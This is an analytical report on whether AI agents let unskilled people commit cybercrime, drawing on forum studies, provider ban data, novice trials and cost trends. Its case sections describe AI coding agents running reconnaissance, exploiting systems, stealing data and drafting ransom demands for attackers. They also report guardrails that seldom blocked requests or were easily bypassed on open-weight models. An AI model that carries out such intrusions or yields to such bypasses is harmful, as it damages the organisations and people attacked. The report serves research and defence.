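Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, examined 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, including invitation-only forums for experts and sites for beginners. They rated the technical level of 40% of the conversations as low, 28% as medium and 32% as high. "Low" meant that nobody in the thread seemed to know more about AI than an ordinary chatbot user. Unskilled people were clearly interested, but the ratings describe conversations, not individuals, and don't show who got anything to work. Some participants were probably security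 analysts posing as criminals. Dupont and colleagues concluded that offenders' use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity".

Both studies have to infer what people do from what they write. Hughes and colleagues argue that real success with AI would have left traces on the forums, such as tutorials and a market in tools built around AI, as success with earlier techniques did. This is a good argument about beginners, who ask for help in public and like to show off, but a weaker one about people who make money from a method and don't want competitors. The researchers also acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram.

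### "Dark AI" products

The forums had a market in "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of guardrails and often as specially trained for crime. WormGPT is the best known. A product that worked as advertised could have let people with little technical skill hack, just as booters let them launch denial-of-service attacks.

Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to these products and many excited posts from people whose chatbot had discussed something illegal, but very little discussion of what anyone had achieved with the products. In 2024, people who said they had developed one widely reported product withdrew it, writing that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same or better results without it.

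Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products in 50 threads. WormGPT came up in 13 threads and FraudGPT in nine, but 21 of the products appeared only once or twice. Some seemed unfinished, or disappeared within months because nobody bought them. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the anonymity network Tor. Five Dark AI names came up 109 times in about 373,000 posts and comments, or roughly once in every 3,400.

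Hughes and colleagues also cite a study, carried out by Lin and colleagues in 2023, that traced 212 criminal AI services to eight underlying systems. This is much like booter reselling. A booter's customer can see within minutes whether the target has gone offline, but the buyer of a Dark AI subscription may not know enough to judge the code it produces, which makes it easy to sell a poor product to beginners.

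Buyers also had reason to distrust sellers. On the forum Exploit.in, one member suspected that an expensive AI program for making scam calls could secretly send stolen passwords to its developer. Cova and colleagues had found free phishing kits that did this 17 years earlier.

Open-weight models are an alternative to Dark AI, but they take some setting up. One person on Dread offered $120 an hour for help with the setup, and at least two others replied that they could do it. As with the leaked Zeus code, free software created work for people who could run it for others.

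Since early 2024, discussion of Dark AI has declined and forum members have turned mainly to mainstream models. The failure of Dark AI products is therefore weak evidence about AI in general, and mostly shows that small sellers had little to add to models anyone could already use.

### Bots, search spam and romance fraud

AI made more difference in schemes that were already automated and earn very little each time. Search spammers, for example, fill websites with text, try to rank them high in Google's results, and earn money from advertisements. From 2024 they complained of falling income, because people were asking chatbots or reading Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites. Many responded by using AI to produce even more pages, and others generated e-books to sell. Hughes and colleagues report that such schemes often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week, and that most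 still need a lot of manual editing.

Mailing lists became saturated in a similar way. Some spammers have begun trying to get chatbots to recommend a client's brand. Their experience with fake accounts and spam sites may help, since chatbots draw on public websites.

Some romance fraudsters used AI to write to more victims at once, while others used cloned voices and generated pictures to be more convincing to a few. One forum member described answering every message with a cloned voice and occasionally making a video call with a false face. Such tools replace some skill in acting and video editing, but the fraudster still has to find people and keep them interested. Another member guessed that if 5,000 people on the forum copied a popular scheme with an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. This guess is consistent with the results of the pharmacy affiliates, most of whom earned almost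 nothing.

AI also took away some of their victims. Forum members complained that lonely people were turning to AI companions, and that everyone else had become more suspicious of strangers online. Some sellers of sexual content now advertised that customers would talk to a real person, and advised each other to charge more for this.

Fake sexual images of real people are a different case. In 2023, one forum seller offered to make them for $1 each, and the buyer had to supply only a photograph. As with a booter, the abuser doesn't need to get money from the victim. AI may have increased unskilled people's ability to do harm most in this area, and Hughes and colleagues consider AI-assisted harassment more urgent than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. Dupont and colleagues excluded threads about such images because most came from low-level hacking forums and seemed peripheral to their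 question, so their results omit a form of abuse in which amateurs were probably especially active.

### Coding with Claude becomes ordinary

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. The extension added about 11,000 threads a month, compared with 2,600 before. Changes in what the researchers collected may explain part of the increase, but threads that mention Claude also rose quickly in early 2026.

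In January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They mostly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, and much less for anything specific to crime. Beginners complained that they couldn't get useful results without expertise. People who finished a project often announced it and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for software work fell and freelance jobs became scarce, so coding with AI soon gave nobody much of an advantage.

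Until the end of 2025, there was almost no discussion of using agents to run servers, manage botnets or cash out. There was some in 2026, mostly about bots and dull maintenance work. This is a modest step toward the stand-alone complex, since such work is one limit on the growth of criminal businesses.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for the earlier years. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of which a language model had flagged as relevant to AI coding. Since they had found that flagged threads make coding seem more important than it is, the 2026 sample is better for learning how people fared with AI coding than for estimating how many tried it.

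AI made inroads with cybercriminals in 2026, but people who could already program got most of the benefit. The University of Edinburgh's headline about an earlier version of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, no longer fits the researchers' findings.

### Less talk of AI near the money

Sundriyal and colleagues can show at which stage of a fraud people discuss AI. They sorted the nine Dread communities by stage and searched everything posted between February 2018 and January 2026 for 32 AI-related terms:

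| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on bank accounts | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The small size of the communities for the last two stages doesn't explain the gap. If their members had mentioned AI at the average rate for all nine communities, there would have been about 19 mentions in the bank account community and 33 in the laundering community. Members first mentioned AI in May 2024 in the bank account community and in February 2025 in the laundering community.

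If payment is the main bottleneck for beginners, as it was for most spammers, AI that helps mainly with tools won't raise their income much. But word counts measure only what people talk about. Sundriyal and colleagues point out that people who carry out frauds may not discuss their work on a semi-public forum. People can also use AI to write to a bank or a victim without thinking it worth mentioning.

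### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Anthropic can see some of the activity that people don't discuss. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger group of banned accounts because they had enough detail to compare with ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques.

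About two thirds of the account holders (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network they had broken into. Most therefore used Claude to prepare attacks rather than to carry them out.

About 80% of this group misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The way the group was selected may have raised the figure, because a long coding session probably leaves more detail than a short chat. Using an agent also doesn't mean the agent carried out an attack, since many people use Claude Code just to write programs.

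Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and how serious the actual or possible consequences were. Security specialists often multiply such factors instead, so that the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. Multiplying would give a zero to someone who builds working malware but has no known victim, and the company wants to notice that person early. An inexperienced user who creates something dangerous by accident can also get a substantial score. A high score therefore means that an account deserves attention, whether or not an attack succeeded.

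The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, but the techniques people asked about barely changed, and the median account used 16 of them in both periods. A modest general rise in scores could explain both facts if many accounts had been just below the cutoff. For example, if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points would produce the whole increase.

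Better detection could also have produced some of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. It could explain all of the rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That seems a lot for six months, but it isn't impossible, because the company was actively looking for the most dangerous users. Guru and colleagues also point to changes in what people asked for. Requests for help finding the accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, and requests for help automatically copying data out rose by 6.2%. Both suggest that the person is already inside a network. These changes are small, though, and can't account for most of the rise by themselves.

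The researchers write that the number of offenders using AI is growing. Percentages from a selected group of accounts can't show this, because the share of risky accounts can rise while their number stays the same or falls.

### Does a low correlation mean that skill no longer matters?

Guru and colleagues also rated each user's technical sophistication, which forms part of the score. To find out whether skilled users were more dangerous in other respects, they compared this rating with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. They conclude that technical skill has become a poor guide to how much a model helps an attacker.

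The way accounts entered the study may have weakened the correlation. Suppose Anthropic investigates users who either seem skilled or ask for something dangerous. Unskilled people would enter the data only if their requests were dangerous, while some skilled people would enter it with milder requests. Skill would then seem to matter less among the banned accounts than it does among everyone who tries to misuse the model.

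The correlation also doesn't show how many of the 832 were amateurs, because it could be 0.28 in a group of mostly experts or mostly beginners. Guru and colleagues write that they saw more people of low and middling skill using Claude in live operations during the second half-year. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but they give no number. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing the share of low-skilled users in each period and how many of them got into a real network.

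### Why the two studies differ

Hughes and colleagues and Guru and colleagues observed different people in different ways:

| | Hughes and colleagues | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Members of open forums | Users Anthropic caught and could describe in detail |
| Evidence | What they wrote about AI | What they asked Claude to do |
| Period | November 2022 to July 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
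| People missing | Closed groups, and anyone who keeps quiet | Users of other models, and anyone not caught |

Anthropic's data cover only people who had done something the company considered malicious. Anthropic might not have noticed a forum member who used Claude to build an ordinary-looking website for a fraud, and one who tried to write malware but gave up after an hour might not have left enough detail to be included. The forum study includes both kinds of people but leaves out state-backed groups. Anthropic's data include at least one large espionage campaign, whose operators got the maximum score of 100.

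The numbers are also consistent with both being right. The nine Dread communities alone had 50,761 user accounts, and the 832 banned accounts are equal to less than 2% of that number. A few hundred people could be doing increasingly dangerous things with Claude while most forum users get little from it. Even if all 832 were amateurs, a researcher reading a few thousand threads could easily miss them.

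A provider's records are better evidence of use than forum posts, because people misjudge how much a tool helps them and may hide what works. But the records mostly show attempts. Claude can write a program for a user who then fails to get it onto anyone's computer, and Anthropic often can't tell. Hughes and colleagues asked whether AI had changed who succeeds and who earns money, and a rise in risky requests doesn't show whether it has.

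The studies agree fairly well on timing, and both suggest that coding agents had become a common tool among offenders by early 2026. The second half of the period Anthropic studied ran from about September 2025 to March 2026, and forum members took up Claude in large numbers from January 2026. How much an unskilled person gains from a coding agent is still in dispute.

Both groups may be biased. Anthropic sells its models partly on their safety, and outsiders can't check which accounts it left out. The forum study depends on how two readers interpreted posts, and its authors had argued for years that people exaggerate the role of technical skill in cybercrime.

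### What defenders and police report

People who work against online abuse are more convinced that AI has let in newcomers. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, held five day-long workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Experts in all five fields worried about attackers' use of AI. They said it made harmful content faster and cheaper to produce, and that people no longer needed much skill to do so. For instance, one scammer could now supervise many chatbots instead of writing to a few victims. The experts thought that methods well-funded groups develop eventually reach people with less money and knowledge.

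These experts know kinds of abuse that hacking forums hardly cover, so their views carry more weight on fake images and propaganda than on breaking into computers. But they mostly see the content and not the people who made it, so they may not be able to tell whether ten times as many scam messages come from ten times as many scammers or from the same ones with better tools. The workshops also took place between March 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents became common among offenders. Most of the researchers work for Google.

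The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million, according to figures cited by Sundriyal and colleagues. So fraudsters do use AI at the stage where victims lose money, even though those on Dread hardly mention using it at that stage. The average loss was about $40,000, which suggests that patient, organized groups took much of the money, although a few enormous losses could also have raised the average. These figures give only a rough idea of the scale, because victims can't always tell whether a fraudster used AI.

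The operations OpenAI recently described also look more organized than amateur. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described a large campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, that combined romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. Companies may choose to publish their largest and most interesting cases, so the absence of beginners from these two reports doesn't mean there are none.

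Google's warnings are more relevant to whether low-skilled offenders are taking up agents. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that criminals as well as states were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. However, an attacker with few resources may still be skilled. A good programmer working alone with little money may gain more from a cheap agent than a beginner does, because the programmer can tell when the agent has gone wrong.

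In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that threat activity involving agents had crossed "a significant threshold". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's researchers had found a system that exploited known software flaws without human input. If the operator of such a system no longer has to spot and correct its mistakes, the main obstacle that beginners described on the forums becomes much smaller. But somebody had to build the system first, and one example doesn't show how many unskilled people have access to anything like it.

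## How much can one unskilled person do with an AI agent?

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed record so far of a seemingly unskilled person attacking companies with AI agents. Someone had taken over a server and was using it to attack others. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the intruder's files and passed them to OALABS, a group of security researchers. The files contained logs of more than 1,000 sessions with two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OALABS used these logs and other files to reconstruct break-ins at 14 or more companies.

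### What the attacker did and what the agent did

The attacker picked the targets but did little of the technical work. He often typed no more than "recon this" and left the rest to Claude, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. Claude looked for weak points in the targets' systems, wrote and ran programs to exploit them, and collected data and passwords. After each break-in, it wrote a report estimating what the stolen data might be worth. Codex played only a small part.

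He apparently didn't pay for Claude either. In February 2026 he broke into a server where a software developer was using Claude Code to design websites. Two weeks later he copied the whole server, agent included, to a machine he controlled. His files also contained other stolen copies of Claude.

Guardrails rarely stopped him. OALABS found that Claude blocked nine requests and Codex one. Most of the blocked requests were about how to make money from what he had stolen. He was using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least one generation behind the best models of the time.

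The attacks still took some persistence. More than 1,000 sessions for 14 companies is roughly 70 per company, although he spent some sessions on other things.

He also asked Claude to help edit his CV, which left his full name, location and education in the logs. Later he confirmed his home IP address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

He doesn't seem to have made any money. Claude eventually listed options for him, including extortion and selling the data, but Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirms that he sold data or stole funds. In the four-stage model, the agent greatly raised his chance of getting a working tool and running it. He then failed to stay hidden and, as far as anyone knows, to get paid, but the companies had still lost control of their data.

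### How certain is it that he was unskilled?

The researchers wrote that the agent supplied much of the technical work "that the attacker appeared to lack". They inferred this from his vague instructions, and his carelessness about his identity also suggests inexperience. Neither is strong evidence, because an experienced hacker may also type "recon this" if the agent responds well to it, and a careless person can be technically strong, as the allegations against the Kimwolf suspect suggest.

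Some of what he did required at least a little knowledge. He ran agents remotely on servers he had taken over and moved a stolen installation from one machine to another. According to HEAL Security's summary of the case, he also told Claude which address ranges and domains to examine. Someone who had never used a command line would probably have struggled to do this without asking a chatbot. But he had help here too, since, according to the logs, he used Claude to break into the developer's server.

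He therefore probably had some skill, but not much. The logs don't show what he could do without an agent.

### Other people who broke in with agents

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a more ambitious user of Claude Code, whose campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in one month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude was used at every stage, from finding a way in to sorting the stolen records, working out how much to demand and writing the ransom notes. The demands started at $75,000 in bitcoin, and some exceeded $500,000. Anthropic mentions no payments, so this person may not have made any money either.

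The extortionist was probably not a beginner. Claude worked from a file that set out the person's preferred methods, which targets to pursue first and what to do on entering a new network. Someone could have copied such a file or asked a model to write it, but it more likely came from experience. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team. That may well be true, but replacing a team's labor doesn't show that an agent can replace all the skill of the person who directs it.

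A year later, Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of the report's main examples is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone with Claude access stolen from paying customers, the activist pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then published a search engine where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

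The activist and the OALABS attacker each got into at least 14 organizations, but the activist wanted to expose people and didn't need a ransom. The activist's campaign couldn't get stuck at a payment stage, and it had done its harm as soon as the data was online.

It is less clear that the activist was unskilled. The campaign relied on a previously undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress, and the activist developed the attack with Claude. Either a beginner managed this with an agent's help, or the activist already knew a good deal. Others in the same report clearly had training. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were studying computer and communication engineering, and one of them had interned at a security company. Anthropic also found that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including whom to attack and how to profit.

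The largest campaign by number of victims came to light in October 2026. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reported that, over a couple of weeks, a researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) puts the estimated cost at about $5,000, or roughly $50 per company. A booter customer might pay about the same for two or three months of unlimited attacks.

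The headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) quotes a remark suggesting that the attacks were beyond an ordinary beginner. The remark doesn't show how much of the skill came from the hacker and how much from the agents.

A different kind of scheme provides better evidence of dependence on AI. In 2025 Anthropic described North Korean workers who had fraudulently obtained well-paid remote jobs as software engineers. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks, or even to communicate professionally, without AI. But they had a state's support, and their employers paid them a salary, so they didn't have to find a way to turn stolen data into money.

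### Japanese teenagers and ChatGPT

Police in Tokyo have arrested several teenagers who used ChatGPT in computer crimes. In these cases it helped to write or improve a program, and the boys handled the other steps themselves:

| Target | Age of the accused | Signs of earlier skill | Harm, according to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten Mobile, a phone company | 14, 15 and 16 | Made their own program | About 2,500 phone lines fraudulently obtained and sold |
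| Kaikatsu Club, an internet café chain | 17 | Said that finding weaknesses was fun | About 7.25 million sets of member information taken |
| Bandai Channel, a streaming service | 15 | Had programmed since about fourth grade and found the weakness himself | 46,812 accounts canceled and the service briefly suspended |

The Rakuten Mobile group is the only one of the three known to have earned money. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the boys sold the lines for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency (around $50,000, or $20 a line). Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* reports that they had bought stolen logins through the messaging app Telegram and used ChatGPT to make their scheme more efficient. Phone lines are easy to resell, so getting paid was much simpler for them than for someone holding a company's stolen files.

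Weak identity checks also helped them. In an August 2025 letter to the company, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote that existing customers could order additional lines without showing identity documents again. It also wrote that the group had obtained working logins for at least 7,002 lines, belonging to 4,609 people.

In the Kaikatsu Club case, Jiji Press's *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that the boy admitted the charges. His motive suggests that he had looked for weaknesses before, but it doesn't show how skilled he was.

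The Bandai Channel case is clearer. The boy found the weakness by analyzing the service's data traffic, and he carried on after the company tried to block him, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*. The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* reports that he used ChatGPT to create a program that automated the attack. Perhaps he could have written it himself, but more slowly. Teenagers also carried out large breaches before such tools existed, so we can infer little about what AI contributed from the boys' ages alone.

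### Why cases can't show how common this is

The cases prove that one person with an agent can break into more than a dozen organizations, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed, because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. The OALABS attacker's logs would look the same whether he was the only one to succeed out of ten people with his abilities who made a serious attempt (a 10% success rate) or out of 10,000 (0.01%).

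The known cases are also unrepresentative because of how they come to light. OALABS got its logs because the attacker kept them on someone else's server, a mistake a careful professional would be less likely to make. Anthropic, by contrast, writes that it publishes its most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical.

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported on a larger collection of logs that attackers had left behind. Novices had limited success with AI, while advanced users achieved far more. This matches the forum research, in which most beginners got little out of AI, and suggests that the OALABS attacker did unusually well for his ability.

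### Experiments with novices

Experiments let researchers count the failures that are missing from the cases. Most experiments use capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants try to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or solving a similar puzzle.

In an early trial in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), novices completed 22% more phases of an attack with a language model than without one (39 versus 32). Skilled hackers completed 6% fewer with the model. The difference in completion rates wasn't statistically significant. Participants also used the model only in the second of two challenges, so the novices may have improved through practice.

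In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested how much code from mid-2025 models helps beginners. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with AI-generated code or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (margin of error 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A separate analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it, with a margin of error from 46% to 72%. A 50% chance would mean no difference. With only eight tasks, this analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

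Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants closed 47% of the gap to the best ones. If the researchers ranked people by their results without AI, part of this gain did not come from AI, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next anyway.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the strongest trial, which the research institute RAND carried out for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete chains of attack. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

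On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the effects on finishing a whole chain were not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. If each group had 40 novices and AI raised the share who finished from 30% to 48%, the margin of error would be about 21 points either way, which is larger than the gain. The trial therefore can't show whether AI helped novices a lot or hardly at all on the easiest chain. It is more informative about the harder chains, where even people with AI almost always failed.

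AI helped the novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or enough encouragement to continue. This could matter outside the laboratory even if few beginners reach the end, because more of them would start and keep trying. Guardrails slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more further attempts.

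Other studies are too small or too loosely controlled to settle the question. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used an agent built for security testing. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that language models helped people detect intrusions, but that is a defensive task.

In a much larger comparison, by contrast, experienced teams gained a lot from agents, but the results were weaker for less-skilled teams, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used agents in a competition with 958 that didn't. The company didn't assign teams at random, so the teams with agents may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits what forum members said about needing experience to recognize AI's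 mistakes.

Beginners may also solve problems without learning how. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of data from a student security competition at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2026 the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes. Improvement rates before and after AI tools became common differed by 43 percentage points, though other changes in the competition or its participants could explain part of that. Kearns and colleagues argue that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. If so, an agent is more like a booter than a borrowed script, because its users get a result without learning how to produce it.

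### The same challenges with newer agents

The trials tested models that were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND's researchers later gave the challenges from their own trial to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants, with eight hours and the help of chatbots, had almost never solved the harder ones.

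The researchers gave the agent simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a program got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. An agent can write the attack program on request, so a script kiddie no longer depends on a toolmaker for attacks of this kind.

No novices took part in this test, though. Experienced researchers chose the agents' instructions and could recognize a stuck program, which a beginner might mistake for a failed attack or a slow one. In one case a model also used progress that another model had made, so not every run started from scratch. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why the agents solved challenges that nearly all the human participants had failed. But a trial with novices would show whether they can do as well with these agents as the researchers did.

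Models have continued to improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks. Anthropic restricts access to that model. As of August 2026, Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models, so the intrusions it describes all involved weaker models.

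Challenges and ranges are also easier than many real targets because nobody is watching for intruders and trying to remove them. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests. But the OALABS attacker got into at least 14 real companies with an older model than the ones in RAND's second test, so some real networks can't be much harder to enter than the exercises.

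## What should be expected as AI agents get cheaper?

A phishing kit contains a copy of one company's login page. When the company redesigns the page, or filters start detecting the copy, a user who can't program has to wait for someone to release a new version. Shared bot code breaks in much the same way. An AI agent can read the error message, change the code and try again.

An agent can also carry out several stages of a scheme. International Business Times UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) describes an AI system that built and ran an attack in under six hours and collected thousands of logins. Someone using a kit would have had to do much of that work themselves.

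Kits have advantages too. Copying one costs nothing, and it behaves the same way for everyone. An agent costs money each time it runs, and it can make mistakes that a beginner doesn't notice. Its results also depend on the software that passes information to the model and lets it carry out a series of steps. Guru and colleagues found that the espionage group with the highest risk score used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude Code run large parts of an attack without supervision. Few amateurs could build such software, but a toolmaker could sell it as a kit with an agent inside, or it could leak.

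### An agent in the four-stage model

In the four-stage model, a kit gave its user a 0.0135 chance of success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent raises the chance of running the tool properly from 0.5 to 0.9 and the chance of avoiding detection from 0.3 to 0.5.

| Stage | Kit | Agent | Agent, with easy payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the tool | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Running it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
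| Avoiding detection | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Getting paid | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole scheme | 0.0135 | 0.0405 | 0.3645 |
| Same scheme without a payment stage | 0.135 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

The agent triples the chance of success, to about one in 25. That gain is much smaller than the kit's 18-fold gain because nine in ten of those who reach the last stage still don't get paid.

If payment also became easy for agent users, more than one in three of their attempts would succeed. A kit user with the same easy payment would succeed 12% of the time, three times as often as an agent user without it. A new way of collecting money could therefore raise success rates more than a better hacking tool. Once payment was easy, detection would be the main obstacle to abuse, so defenders would gain most by improving it.

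The table leaves out the price of an attempt, which determines how many attempts are worth making. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long practice attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost about $46. If a real attempt cost the same and succeeded 4.05% of the time, each success would cost about $1,140, and attacking people with less than that to lose would be unprofitable. If the price fell 13-fold, each success would cost about $87, and many households and small businesses would become worthwhile targets.

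### How fast prices are falling

That 13-fold fall is the research group Epoch AI's estimate for a single year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how the group calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a new ability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

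*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in prices, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and finds that running the best models has become more expensive. After two years, a $46 attempt would cost $1.84 if prices fell 5-fold a year and 27 cents if they fell 13-fold.

Neither estimate measures the price of abuse. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article argued that finished work gets cheaper more slowly than test answers, because someone still has to pay for retries and for people to check the results. That argument applies less to an abuser who doesn't care about mistakes, since other people suffer much of the harm from a failed attempt.

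In spam, an average renter could come close to breaking even by paying the bulk price, which was about 24 times lower than the retail price. At a rate of 13-fold a year, AI prices would fall 24-fold in about 15 months.

Computing power is unlikely to limit the use of agents for long. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on the best models, or almost 2 billion on a cheap one. Even a tiny share of these would give abusers a lot of labor.

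### How soon anyone can download the ability

Nobody can cut off the users of an open-weight model, so it matters a great deal how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with closed models, whose makers keep the weights private.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, with earlier closed models. AISI had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found gaps of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so we can't tell whether the gap has widened again, but it may have, because the best closed models improved sharply in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American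 models.

Even with a half-year gap, amateurs will have powerful tools. In AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, the model that the OALABS attacker used to break into at least 14 companies. The simulated network had no active defenders, but someone could now attempt similar break-ins with an agent that no provider can switch off.

GLM-5.3 is stronger. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple methods got past its guardrails 64% to 100% of the time, but never past those of Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and their comparison suggests a smaller gap than Epoch AI's. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that guardrails hardly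 hindered its tests of the earlier open-weight models.

The cheapest models may matter most for bulk abuse. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers increasingly worry about cheap models, though the most powerful ones get most of the attention.

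### Attempts should grow faster than income

As agents get cheaper, the number of attempts should grow faster than the money abusers make. An abuser who pays $1,000 per attempt will choose targets carefully, but at $1 per attempt, they can also try targets they will probably fail against. This happened with spam, where one pharmacy campaign sent 12.4 million messages for each order.

Better agents make each attempt more likely to work. If agents tripled the chance of success and attempts rose tenfold, successes would rise 30-fold. Break-ins could therefore grow as fast as attempts, or faster. Attackers' income is less likely to keep up, because banks can still block payments and many victims have little that a thief can sell.

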